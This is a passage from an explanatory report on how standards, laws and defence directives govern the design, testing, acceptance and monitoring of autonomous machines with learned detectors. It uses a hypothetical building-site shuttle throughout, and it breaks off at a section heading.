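The makers would get about seven false alarms a year if the shuttle stayed exactly at its limit. They would typically notice a doubling within a week or so, and a fivefold rise within a day or two. The count has to come from a separate sensor or from people reviewing video.

BMW's engineers also want monitoring to reveal when the surroundings no longer match the model behind the safety argument. For the shuttle, this means counting encounters with people carrying boards. At the miss rate in the staged tests, failures to detect these people would alone use up the allowance of 1 in 1,000 once about one encounter in 130 involved someone carrying a board. An alarm set at one in 500 would leave time to act, and the site's delivery records would give an earlier warning.

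Workers will notice things that no indicator measures, such as a shuttle that stops close to kneeling people. They need an easy way to report these events without being blamed, and the reports should reach the director and the assessor as well as the makers. Whoever accepted the risk can't reconsider that decision without knowing about these events. Someone should also check which claim in the safety case each report affects.

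### Can software keep the assessment up to date?

Much of this monitoring is repetitive, and the European standards organisation ETSI has published a method for automating it. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) applies to any kind of AI system. The method is meant to replace occasional audits with frequent automatic checks and to help companies meet their monitoring duties under the EU's AI Act.

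An organisation collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards and its own policies. It sorts them under "quality dimensions" such as accuracy, lists the risks for each, and turns them into measurable requirements, each with an automatic measurement. Stakeholders approve this plan, and approve it again after any significant change. Software then gathers evidence, compares it with the thresholds and reports whether the system conforms. A new cycle can start on a schedule or after an event such as a drop in performance.

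Several of ETSI's requirements would suit the shuttle. ETSI requires a stated frequency for each check, a justification, based on the intended use, for each threshold, and a description of the measurement's uncertainty. The count of late confirmations fits this format well. Each system must also have a named risk owner with the authority to accept risks and spend money on reducing them, which describes the director's role.

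ETSI also foresees a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke using live data. Automatic revocation makes sense for the shuttle, provided that it stops the vehicle and doesn't just change a status on a screen. Automatic renewal is harder to defend, because even when the measurements are good, the site may have a new danger that nobody is measuring.

The specification also has gaps when applied to a machine that can injure people. Its minimum list of quality dimensions contains bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but not safety. The list is open, and ETSI (2026) said when announcing the specification that the method covers safety, so the shuttle's makers could add safety to the list, but they would have to supply the hazard analysis themselves. ETSI's two worked examples concern a support assistant that might leak personal data and a system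 that forecasts demand, so they offer little help with stopping distances or people the sensors miss.

ETSI also allows a provider to assess itself. The shuttle's makers would then choose the thresholds, run the measurements, review the results and declare that the shuttle conforms. ETSI calls for objectivity in every mode, but only the other two modes, third-party assessment and certification, involve an outside body. The director should insist on one of those for the shuttle.

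A conformity report on the shuttle would still show only that it meets the requirements someone chose. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the related point that conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard that ETSI draws on, doesn't certify that a deployed machine is safe. ETSI's method goes further by measuring the system itself, but the safety case still needs an argument that the chosen requirements are enough.

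One of ETSI's rules removes a risk from the assessment once an organisation accepts it, which would be dangerous on the building site. The director might reasonably accept the risk to people carrying boards while they account for one in 10,000 of the shuttle's encounters. If the makers then stopped measuring that risk, the automatic reports could still show that the shuttle conformed when the proportion reached one in 100.

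## How do civil standards and laws cover design, testing and acceptance?

The makers choose some of the requirements that a conformity report covers, and standards committees and legislators set the rest. The standards and laws that apply depend on where the machine works. Inside the fence, the shuttle counts as machinery. If its makers sold a delivery van with the same detector for use on public roads, they would need a different approval based on different documents, even though the worker carrying plasterboard would be just as hard to detect.

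### When does a standard bind anyone?

A company can follow, adapt or ignore a voluntary standard unless a customer writes it into a contract. Courts and regulators may still treat it as evidence of good practice, so ignoring it carries some risk.

Under European Union product law, legislators set broad safety requirements, and European standards bodies write detailed standards to match. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. A maker may use another method but must then show that it meets those requirements. The presumption doesn't cover dangers that the standard leaves out. Aviation authorities publish "acceptable means of compliance", which work in much the same way.

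A company must comply with the law whatever standard it has followed. The law is often less specific than the standards, so a company may be legally required to make a machine safe but find nearly all the practical detail in voluntary standards.

### Five standards for one van

Makers of automated road vehicles mostly work with five voluntary documents. One of these, ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver or someone else could prevent the harm. The ratings determine how rigorous the development must be. When a van has no driver to step in, many hazards end up at a more demanding level.

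ISO 21448 (2022) covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for AI components. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the whole automated driving system, from design to validation. UL 4600, an American standard now in its third edition, covers the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a design method or a pass mark.

The van's makers would use ISO/PAS 8800 to check whether their pictures included enough large objects, ISO/TS 5083 to combine the detector with the brakes and the fallback, and UL 4600 to check whether the finished safety argument left anything out. The five documents overlap, but none specifies how many people the detector is allowed to miss. ISO 21448 calls for an acceptance criterion but leaves its value to the team.

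### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that sets international vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum adopted identical sets of rules in two votes because two treaties govern the field. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 treaty took part in the first vote, which was unanimous. Under that treaty, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted to add the rules to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition.

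The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, binds the countries that apply it. The forum's officials expect it to enter into force in January 2027. The 1998 version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must put it through its own legal process, and that a country that decides against it must give the forum its reasons in writing.

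Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers at Covington, summarises the UN rules for systems that perform the entire driving task within an operational design domain, including those that may ask a driver to take over. A manufacturer must have a safety management system that governs how it handles safety from development to use on the road. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and submit a safety case. After release, it must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events.

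GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an online register of vehicle rules, lists late amendments on test methods, proposed in June. They would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. They also cover track tests that confirm a manufacturer's results. These provisions address a problem the shuttle's makers had, which is that a simulator that matches reality in rain may be wrong in low sun.

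The required level of safety is defined less precisely. The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but only "as a general concept". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, quotes a rule from the draft that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but finds no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Their absence was deliberate. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that a chairman of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

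Officials are drafting guidance to help authorities apply the rules consistently. The draft is due to return to the working group in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). One proposal for the text, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a careful driver would do. They could model a reference driver, assess behaviour, or combine methods, and no approach would count as better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore measure the same van against different reference drivers and reach opposite results.

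Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because if one country's authority accepts a weak safety case, the van can be sold in all the others. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also applied to those that only receive another's approval. The British delegate answered that they applied only to the authority granting it. The quality of the check therefore depends on which authority the manufacturer approaches.

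A numerical limit would also have caused problems, because no manufacturer could demonstrate a very low death rate before release and the right figure differs between road networks. However, Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as the start of an evolving framework but cautioned against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

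### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but many of its provisions were not yet in force at the start of 2026, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*. The van would first need type approval, a technical assessment that is to include the UN regulation. It would then need authorisation from the Secretary of State for Transport, who must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. After that, a regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions, and independent investigators can examine incidents.

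A statement of safety principles will guide the authorisation decision. The government published a draft in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The trade body techUK adds in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the final statement needs Parliament's approval and that a further consultation on the wider framework should follow around the turn of the year. A separate permit scheme covers passenger services. Ministers laid its regulations before Parliament in April 2026, as the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced.

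The draft sets the standard at "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) presents this as higher than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody has defined the phrase precisely. People in workshops the department commissioned found it somewhat ambiguous and described careful driving through behaviour such as anticipating hazards. The Dutch vehicle authority's model driver for assessing automated lane keeping is more concrete, being someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

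The department also based its approach on behaviour. Its ten principles cover matters such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, adapting to the weather, and staying within the vehicle's design limits. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as one. This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because an examiner can learn much less about a learned detector from a short test than about a person, whose abilities go together in more familiar ways. A human driver who stops for people will also stop for a man carrying a board, but the van could stop correctly for 50 pedestrians during a test and never meet the kind it misses.

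Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a percentage by which collisions must fall. The department declined because Britain has no large driverless fleet, so there would be too little data to show whether a vehicle met the target. Collision statistics also arrive after the authorisation decision. Both points hold for collision rates, but they don't rule out targets that a company could test before authorisation, such as the shuttle's limit on late or missed confirmations.

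The sixth principle addresses the case of the ten workers whose risk rose while everyone else's fell. Vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". In the same consultation, the department also states that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. That statement would protect the ten workers outright, but under the sixth principle someone could argue that a fourfold increase for ten people was proportionate to the benefit for 190.

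*Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, by the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne, objects that the draft does not expressly cover cyber resilience, data collection or monitoring. The department intends other parts of the framework to cover cyber resilience, software updates and the handover of control to a person. This is reasonable if those parts are in place before the first authorisations.

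### The United States and California

No US federal rule sets a safety standard for automated driving. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the federal vehicle safety standards, which cover areas such as brakes and crash protection. By law these standards must be specific and objective, so a requirement to submit a convincing argument that a vehicle is safe would fit them poorly. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, is still working out how its existing rules apply to vehicles without human drivers. Its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) asked for views on research into 81 of those rules.

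Federal control therefore comes mostly after release. NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would clarify NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and aims to replace the current mix of state rules. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, but expects the text to influence American regulators. There is some sign of this influence in a paper NHTSA submitted for an international meeting in October 2026. The paper's possible chapters include safety cases, safety management and behaviour after a crash (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

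California checks autonomous vehicles before they go into service. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A company that charges passengers also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission. The state approves an operating domain and can suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise's. It doesn't publish a collision rate that a company must meet.

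Rules that the department proposed in 2025 would require a car to cover at least 50,000 test miles before its maker moves to the next permit. This is one of the few test quantities that any regulator has put in writing, but the distance is too short to show much about injury risk. If a car covers 50,000 miles without a crash, that shows with 95 per cent confidence that it crashes no more than once per 16,700 miles. Waymo's comparison estimates that human drivers on the same roads would have an injury crash about once per 265,000 miles. The minimum distance is better understood as a way to ensure that a company has some experience.

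### Aircraft

Aviation has the clearest numerical scale. In guidance for large aircraft, European and American authorities allow a failure that could destroy the aircraft no more than once in a billion flight hours. A minor failure may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours, the limit Pai applied to his airport signs. For conventional software, authorities assign each program a level based on the worst failure it could contribute to, instead of trying to measure its failure rate. The level determines how thoroughly the developers must plan, review and test the program.

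That arrangement depends on tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which developers can't do for a trained network. The European agency EASA has been filling the gap with the learning assurance process in its concept paper. Tan notes that the paper classifies applications as Level 1, where AI assists a human, or Level 2, where the two work as a team. Neither level covers an aircraft that flies itself with nobody in charge.

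EASA made its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and consulted on it until February 2026. The proposal contains general specifications and guidance, which EASA planned to apply to particular areas of aviation through later rulemaking. ED-324/ARP6983, the joint European and American standard for developing machine-learning components, was still a draft when Tan wrote in 2026. Until such documents are final, a company seeking to certify a learned component has to agree much of the method with the authority for each project. This lets the authority look closely at each case, but other companies can't easily predict what it will accept.

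### Machinery and robots

If the makers sell the shuttle in the EU, it will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Unlike the directive, the regulation applies in every member state without separate national laws. Makers must assess the risks, meet a long list of essential requirements and declare that the machine conforms. For many machines, they may do this without an outside check.

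The regulation is stricter about safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An outside body (a notified body) must assess any such function, even if the makers have followed a harmonised standard. The makers' risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the way they intend. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and area of movement, and it must record data about its safety decisions. People must always be able to correct it.

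The shuttle's detector may or may not be covered, because it learned from examples but stops learning before delivery, and the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could describe any behaviour that came from training, or only a component that keeps changing in use. The second reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better. Oddly, it would also let the makers assess the detector without a notified body, although the most important fault, the missed plasterboard, has nothing to do with learning in use. A cautious maker would go to a notified body anyway.

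Existing machinery standards specify physical tests, which most of the AI documents lack. ISO 3691-4 requires driverless industrial trucks to detect test objects of stated sizes, including a cylinder 200 millimetres across and 600 long, lying across the truck's path. The cylinder represents a person on the ground, a case that the shuttle's makers nearly forgot. The test suits a laser scanner that reacts to any solid object. A camera-based detector might correctly classify the cylinder as not a person, so that the truck drives on, or it might detect the cylinder and still miss a real worker.

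The functional-safety standards for machines also depend on engineers being able to list and analyse a component's failures. The ISO/IEC 22440 series is meant to extend functional safety to AI, with parts on requirements, guidance and examples. It grew out of a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, and is a technical specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard. It creates a presumption of conformity only if European bodies adopt it as a harmonised standard and the Commission lists it.

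### The EU AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system inside a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law covering that product already requires an outside assessment. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus and postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, and the new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment software and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

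The Act has two lists of product laws and applies differently to the products under each. Its requirements apply directly to products under one list, such as lifts and medical devices, alongside the product's own law. For products under the other list, which include cars and aircraft, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle or aviation rules. The van's makers would therefore not apply most of the Act themselves.

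The Act originally included machinery on the direct list when it passed in 2024. Manufacturers complained that they had to satisfy two overlapping laws. The May 2026 political agreement on the Omnibus appears to address this by exempting machinery from direct application and having the Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead. The shuttle's makers should check the amended text and any added requirements before planning their assessment, because these determine which documents a notified body will ask for.

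Where the Act does apply directly, it covers design and testing in some depth. Providers must manage risks, check that their data are relevant and representative, keep logs and allow for human oversight. They must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand. Much like ISO 21448, the Act requires thresholds but doesn't specify their values.

### The frameworks side by side

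| Framework | Design | Testing | Acceptance | Who checks | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and UL road standards | Hazard analysis, safety requirements, data | Verification and validation against the team's own criteria | A complete safety case | Nobody, unless a customer or authority asks | Values of the criteria |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety management system, stated operating domain | Simulation, track and road, with documented simulator limits | No unreasonable risk; at least a careful driver's level of safety | National approval authority | The model of a careful driver; amount of testing |
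| Britain | Type approval; design for British roads | Evidence for ten draft principles of behaviour | Authorisation as safe and legal | Approval authority, then the Secretary of State | Miss rates; choice of scenarios |
| US federal rules | Standards for the vehicle, none for automated driving | None specific to automated driving | The maker's own certificate | NHTSA, mostly after release | Almost everything about the driving system |
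| California | Stated operating domain | Stages of testing, with and without a safety driver | Deployment permit | State vehicle and utilities regulators | The level of risk |
| EU aviation | Failure limits by severity; AI guidance in preparation | Agreed with the authority | Certificate | EASA | Much of the method for learned components |
| EU machinery | Risk assessment, including intended evolution | Tests that show the essential requirements are met | Declaration of conformity | The maker, or a notified body for self-evolving safety functions | Performance limits for learned components |
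| EU AI Act, where it applies directly | Risk management, data checks, human oversight | Metrics and thresholds set in advance | Conformity assessment | Usually the body that checks the product | Values of the thresholds |

Civil standards and laws cover design better than testing or acceptance. Apart from the US federal rules, every framework for machines that move requires the developer to write down hazards or operating conditions. The shuttle's makers would have to consider wet paths and blind corners under any of these frameworks, but whether they anticipated the worker with plasterboard would still depend on the people doing the analysis.

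The frameworks cover testing unevenly. The UN rules are the most thorough on the types of test and the credibility of simulators, and ISO 3691-4 is the most specific about what to put in front of the machine in a test. Almost no framework states how much testing is enough. Most clearly identify who decides on acceptance but give that person little help in judging how much risk is too much. Britain's Secretary of State and California's vehicle regulator can both refuse approval, but neither has a numerical risk limit to apply.

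### Where the frameworks do give numbers

For learned components, it is mostly true that safety frameworks contain many procedures and hardly any numbers, as critics often complain. The several exceptions follow a pattern.

Standards have set numerical limits on hardware failures for decades. At its most demanding level, ISO 26262 allows less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. ISO 3691-4 calls for person detection at a grade that the machinery standard ISO 13849 defines as between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. Ten shuttles running for a combined 20,000 hours a year would average at most one such failure every 50 years. These limits cover only parts that break. Even with every part working, the same shuttles would miss a worker with plasterboard about every 75 days at the invented rates used earlier and 1,000 encounters a day,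 and more than once a day after interior work began.

Regulators have also set numbers for narrow manoeuvres. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car follows its motorway lane while the driver waits to take over. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds:

t = v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second and t is in seconds. The first term is the time needed if the car brakes at 6 m/s², and the second allows 0.35 seconds to react. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the other vehicle at 60 km/h, v is 11.1 and t is about 1.3 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 14 metres. The other vehicle must also have been visible for a moment before it crossed into the lane. An examiner can stage this on a track and record a pass or a fail.

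The rule works because a cut-in has few variables. Regulators could write a similar rule for a person stepping out from behind a container, with limits for distance, walking speed and wetness. It would test braking and reaction time, but it wouldn't help with people the detector fails to recognise. The new UN rules contain few figures of this sort. One proposed amendment, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), put a deceleration of 4 m/s² into an annex table alongside a fallback response. It also specified that the vehicle should keep images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after. Such a recording would have captured all the misclassifications in Tempe, which began 5.6 seconds before the impact.

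A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative whole-vehicle criterion for comparable transport services, though the manufacturer may justify another. The figure makes it possible to compare safety cases, but nobody can show by testing before release that a vehicle meets it. Even with no deaths, ten shuttles would need a combined 30 million hours of operation, or 1,500 years, to support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. The manufacturer therefore has to calculate the rate from models and smaller tests, and the authority has to decide whether to accept the calculation.

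Civil standards and laws set numerical limits where engineers can count broken parts or where a test track can reproduce the whole situation. They set none for how often a learned component may fail to recognise a person. Legislators could set such a limit for a single task on a known site, as the shuttle's makers did, but a worldwide limit for all streets would be much harder to defend.

### What the rules require after retraining

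Most frameworks cover software changes by specifying who must be told. UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have a system for managing updates and to decide whether each one affects an approved feature. If it does, they must go back to the approval authority. The regulation gives no method for telling whether a retrained detector has become worse at something. In Britain, the Department for Transport left updates out of its principles and expects conditions attached to each authorisation to cover them.

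Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the duties of its manufacturer. A modification counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. If the shuttle's makers had announced monthly retraining from the start, they could argue that no single update was a substantial modification, even if one made the detector miss people it used to find. They would still have to keep the shuttle within their original risk assessment, but nobody outside the company would automatically review it again.

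The AI Act has a similar exemption with a better safeguard, because an assessor has at least seen the planned changes. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider defined in advance don't count as substantial if the first assessment included them.

American medical-device regulation takes this idea furthest. Since 2024, final guidance from the Food and Drug Administration has described a "predetermined change control plan" for devices with AI. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will retrain and test the model, and states the results an update must achieve. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without submitting a new application.

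A plan for the shuttle could allow new training images but no change of camera or network type. Each new version would have to pass the 3,000 recorded encounters and the staged tests with large objects. Some of the recordings would be ones that no earlier version had been tested on, so that the makers don't gradually fit the detector to the test. The plan would also need a rule for cases where a new version detects more people overall but misses someone the old version detected.

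## How do defence frameworks cover design, testing and acceptance?

An army might buy the site shuttle to carry ammunition from a depot to its forward positions. Some of the makers' evidence would still hold, since the brakes work the same way on a wet military track. But the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and defence ministries largely write their own rules. Those rules must allow for an enemy, secret evidence, the law of armed conflict, and commanders who may have good reason to accept more danger than a building site's director would.

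### How an enemy changes the evidence

On the building site, one encounter in 10,000 involved a worker behind a large sheet, and nobody was trying to raise that proportion. An enemy who learns that the detector misses people behind large sheets can give every soldier one. If the detector always misses such people, it will then fail in every encounter instead of one in 10,000, although its peacetime test score stays the same. The army therefore has to test how easily an enemy could find and repeat a failure. The results go out of date quickly, because the enemy learns from each encounter.

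An enemy can also exploit reactions that protect people in peacetime. If a lidar checker brakes for any solid object, the enemy can stop a line of shuttles with a cardboard box and then fire on the shuttles. Stopping, which is usually the safest response on a building site, may therefore be the most dangerous one under fire.

### Safety, lawful use and mission performance

The army needs separate evidence on whether the shuttle endangers its own soldiers, whether using it would be lawful, and whether it delivers the ammunition, because a shuttle can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, it may deliver every load but drive over a wounded man on the way.

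Lawful use matters much more if the army mounts a gun on the shuttle. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds Britain. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Legal reviewers consider, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. Commanders still have to judge each attack, including whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive.

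Good mission performance doesn't settle the legal question. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gun's software marks 95 per cent of enemy vehicles and wrongly marks 2 per cent of all others. On a road with 20 enemy vehicles among 1,000, it would mark 19 enemy vehicles and about 20 others. The army would have found 95 per cent of its targets, but about half the vehicles marked would not be targets. On a front line where nearly every vehicle belongs to the enemy, the same software would make far fewer such mistakes. A legal review therefore has to state the conditions it covers as carefully as an ODD does.

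Secrecy makes all of this evidence harder to challenge. The more people who read a safety case, the more likely one of them is to notice a hazard the project team missed, but an army can show a secret case only to people with clearance. It can partly compensate by appointing cleared reviewers from outside the project and giving them the raw test results.

### What Britain requires at each stage

Britain's main rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that covers everything from personnel software to weapons. "Must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one. These are the main requirements for each stage:

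| Stage | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Take legal advice; assess ethical risks; plan how to meet the ministry's ethical principles | Plan how to monitor performance throughout the system's life |
| Requirements | Analyse hazards that the AI introduces and pass them to the system's safety engineers; show that the training method and data requirements preserve the original intent | State how tests will demonstrate each requirement |
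| Design | Trace the design to the requirements; guard against the failures in the hazard analysis | Justify settings and performance measures |
| Data | Keep training, test and verification data separate; record where the data came from | Show that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
| Model | Supply its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses with it | Make its answers and their uncertainty understandable |
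| Verification and validation | Test across the ODD, at its edges and in realistic rare cases; show safe behaviour outside it; after an update, test old and new behaviour | Give evidence that the testing was sufficient |
| Use and modification | Monitor performance and surroundings; analyse differences between the test setting and the real one | Include the risks of using AI in operating procedures |

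The recommended data properties are the same four that AMLAS uses. The last column also includes the hardest task in testing, which is to show that the tests were enough. For example, a team could claim to have covered the shuttle's ODD after testing it only once in rain, once in fog and once at night.

Another clause limits this loophole by requiring teams to define performance targets and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk. The UK Ministry of Defence leaves risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate, but the directive gives no method for calculating how many test runs they need.

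The team must identify the "military delta", the ways in which military conditions differ from those the product was designed for, and test the AI in those conditions. This requirement is particularly useful for a machine that began as a civilian product. The shuttle's detector learned from pictures of workers in high-visibility vests, but soldiers wear camouflage and may move at night without lights, or through smoke. The 3,000 encounters on the building site provide almost no evidence about whether the detector would work in these conditions. Teams must also analyse security threats, which could include someone planting misleading pictures in the training data.

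### Who approves a British system?

Teams rate each use of AI for ethical risk, including physical harm, by combining impact with likelihood. Minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation concerned, such as the Army. Major risks go to a ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, one of its most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. The ministry's AI policy unit gives special attention to weapons and other contentious uses.

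The rating covers the risk that remains when the safety measures work as intended, so a case can go to the wrong approvers. For example, the shuttle's risk might be major without the lidar checker and moderate with it. If the team assumes that the checker works, the Army can approve the shuttle by itself. The ministry-wide body, which might have asked whether the checker detects people lying in ruts, never examines the case. It would be safer to choose the approvers based on the risk without the checker, and let them decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

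Each organisation also appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer and sends the ministry a yearly statement of ethical assurance. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), these officers make sure that suitable processes exist, but they do not develop, test or certify systems. Their yearly statement can show that the Army has a procedure for assessing shuttles, but not that a particular shuttle stops for people.

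That evidence belongs in the safety case, which existing rules already cover. Teams must add the AI's risks to the wider system's safety case and, where appropriate, comply with Defence Standard 00-056 on system safety and 00-055 on software and other programmable parts.

The UK Ministry of Defence described JSP 936 in 2024 as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A year later, it still considered its work on responsible AI to be at a formative stage. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe an early toolkit from Dstl that begins by quickly sorting risks and follows the directive's levels of approval. *Supporting Resources*, part of an online guide produced with Dstl, lists the full toolkit as unavailable to the general public. Suppliers without access through a ministry contact can therefore read the requirements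 but not all the guidance on meeting them.

### "Safe to operate" and "operate safely"

After Haddon-Cave's report on the Nimrod, the ministry made named senior people, called duty holders, responsible for risks to life. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues describe how this works in the Royal Navy. The navy follows civil safety rules where it can. A duty holder may approve a departure from them for military gain, but more serious risks require a more senior duty holder. In an emergency, a commanding officer may break a rule without approval but must answer for it afterwards.

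On the building site, the shuttle must not leave its ODD. But a commander may send it down a wet slope outside the ODD to reach wounded soldiers, and needs to know that it takes about 19 metres to stop there. The shuttle's makers should therefore describe how it behaves outside its ODD as well as within it.

In the navy, engineers show that the equipment is safe to operate, and training authorities make sure that people operate it safely. Similarly, a civilian car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver needs a licence, so the two checks together cover the car and driver as a team.

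An autonomous system does part of the driver's job, so its decisions don't fit neatly into either equipment inspection or the training and examination of people. Spayne and his co-authors imagine a warship whose software seals a burning compartment with engineers inside because it calculates that the fire will otherwise spread to fuel. Even if every valve works perfectly, the decision could be wrong. The navy would normally address that risk by training and examining a chief engineer, but the people who train chief engineers are not equipped to examine a model's training data, and equipment inspectors have no established way to assess it either.

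Spayne and colleagues propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", which data specialists would assess. A system would first receive interim approval for a particular environment, then full approval after a long record of satisfactory use. The navy could withdraw the approval at any time. They don't specify how long the record must be, and they were still checking the proposal through interviews when they published it.

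The proposal identifies a gap, but the navy may not need a new category to fill it. JSP 936 already requires organisations to name people responsible for matters such as the correctness of training data. One of those people could examine the detector's pictures and report to the existing duty holder, who would still accept the risk from the whole machine. Earning trust through use is more doubtful, because the shuttle could stop for thousands of soldiers and still fail to detect the first one hidden behind a board.

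### Autonomous weapons in the United States

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and substantially revised in January 2023, is much narrower than JSP 936. It covers weapons, so the unarmed ammunition shuttle falls outside it. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

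The 2023 directive sets several requirements for testing:

- Testers must check hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes practical countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or seek further instructions.
- The design must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.
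- After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

For an armed shuttle, the second requirement could mean proving that it stops firing at the edge of an agreed area or after ten minutes, even if someone jams its radio link.

An autonomous weapon also needs senior approval twice, unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review can stop a bad idea before the department has spent much money on it, and the second can consider test results.

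The directive exempts some systems from this review, including certain supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. This distinction is sensible because urgency may justify more risk to one's own soldiers but doesn't change whether a weapon is lawful.

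The directive makes clear who decides and what kinds of test they should expect to see, but it sets no limit on how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. MIL-STD-882E, a separate American standard that also applies to unarmed equipment, includes an example scale of probabilities. The lowest level above elimination is a chance of less than one in a million that an accident will occur over an item's life. The scale helps officials rank risks, but it gives no method for demonstrating that a learned component achieves that figure.

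The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons were under dispute in 2026, as it pushed to put more AI into weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Noah Tan, 2026) argues for updating them. The wording determines which weapons need senior review. If the Pentagon narrowed the definition, a weapon might no longer need that review even though it was no safer, so developers should check which edition is in force before they plan their tests.

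### Proposals for the whole lifecycle

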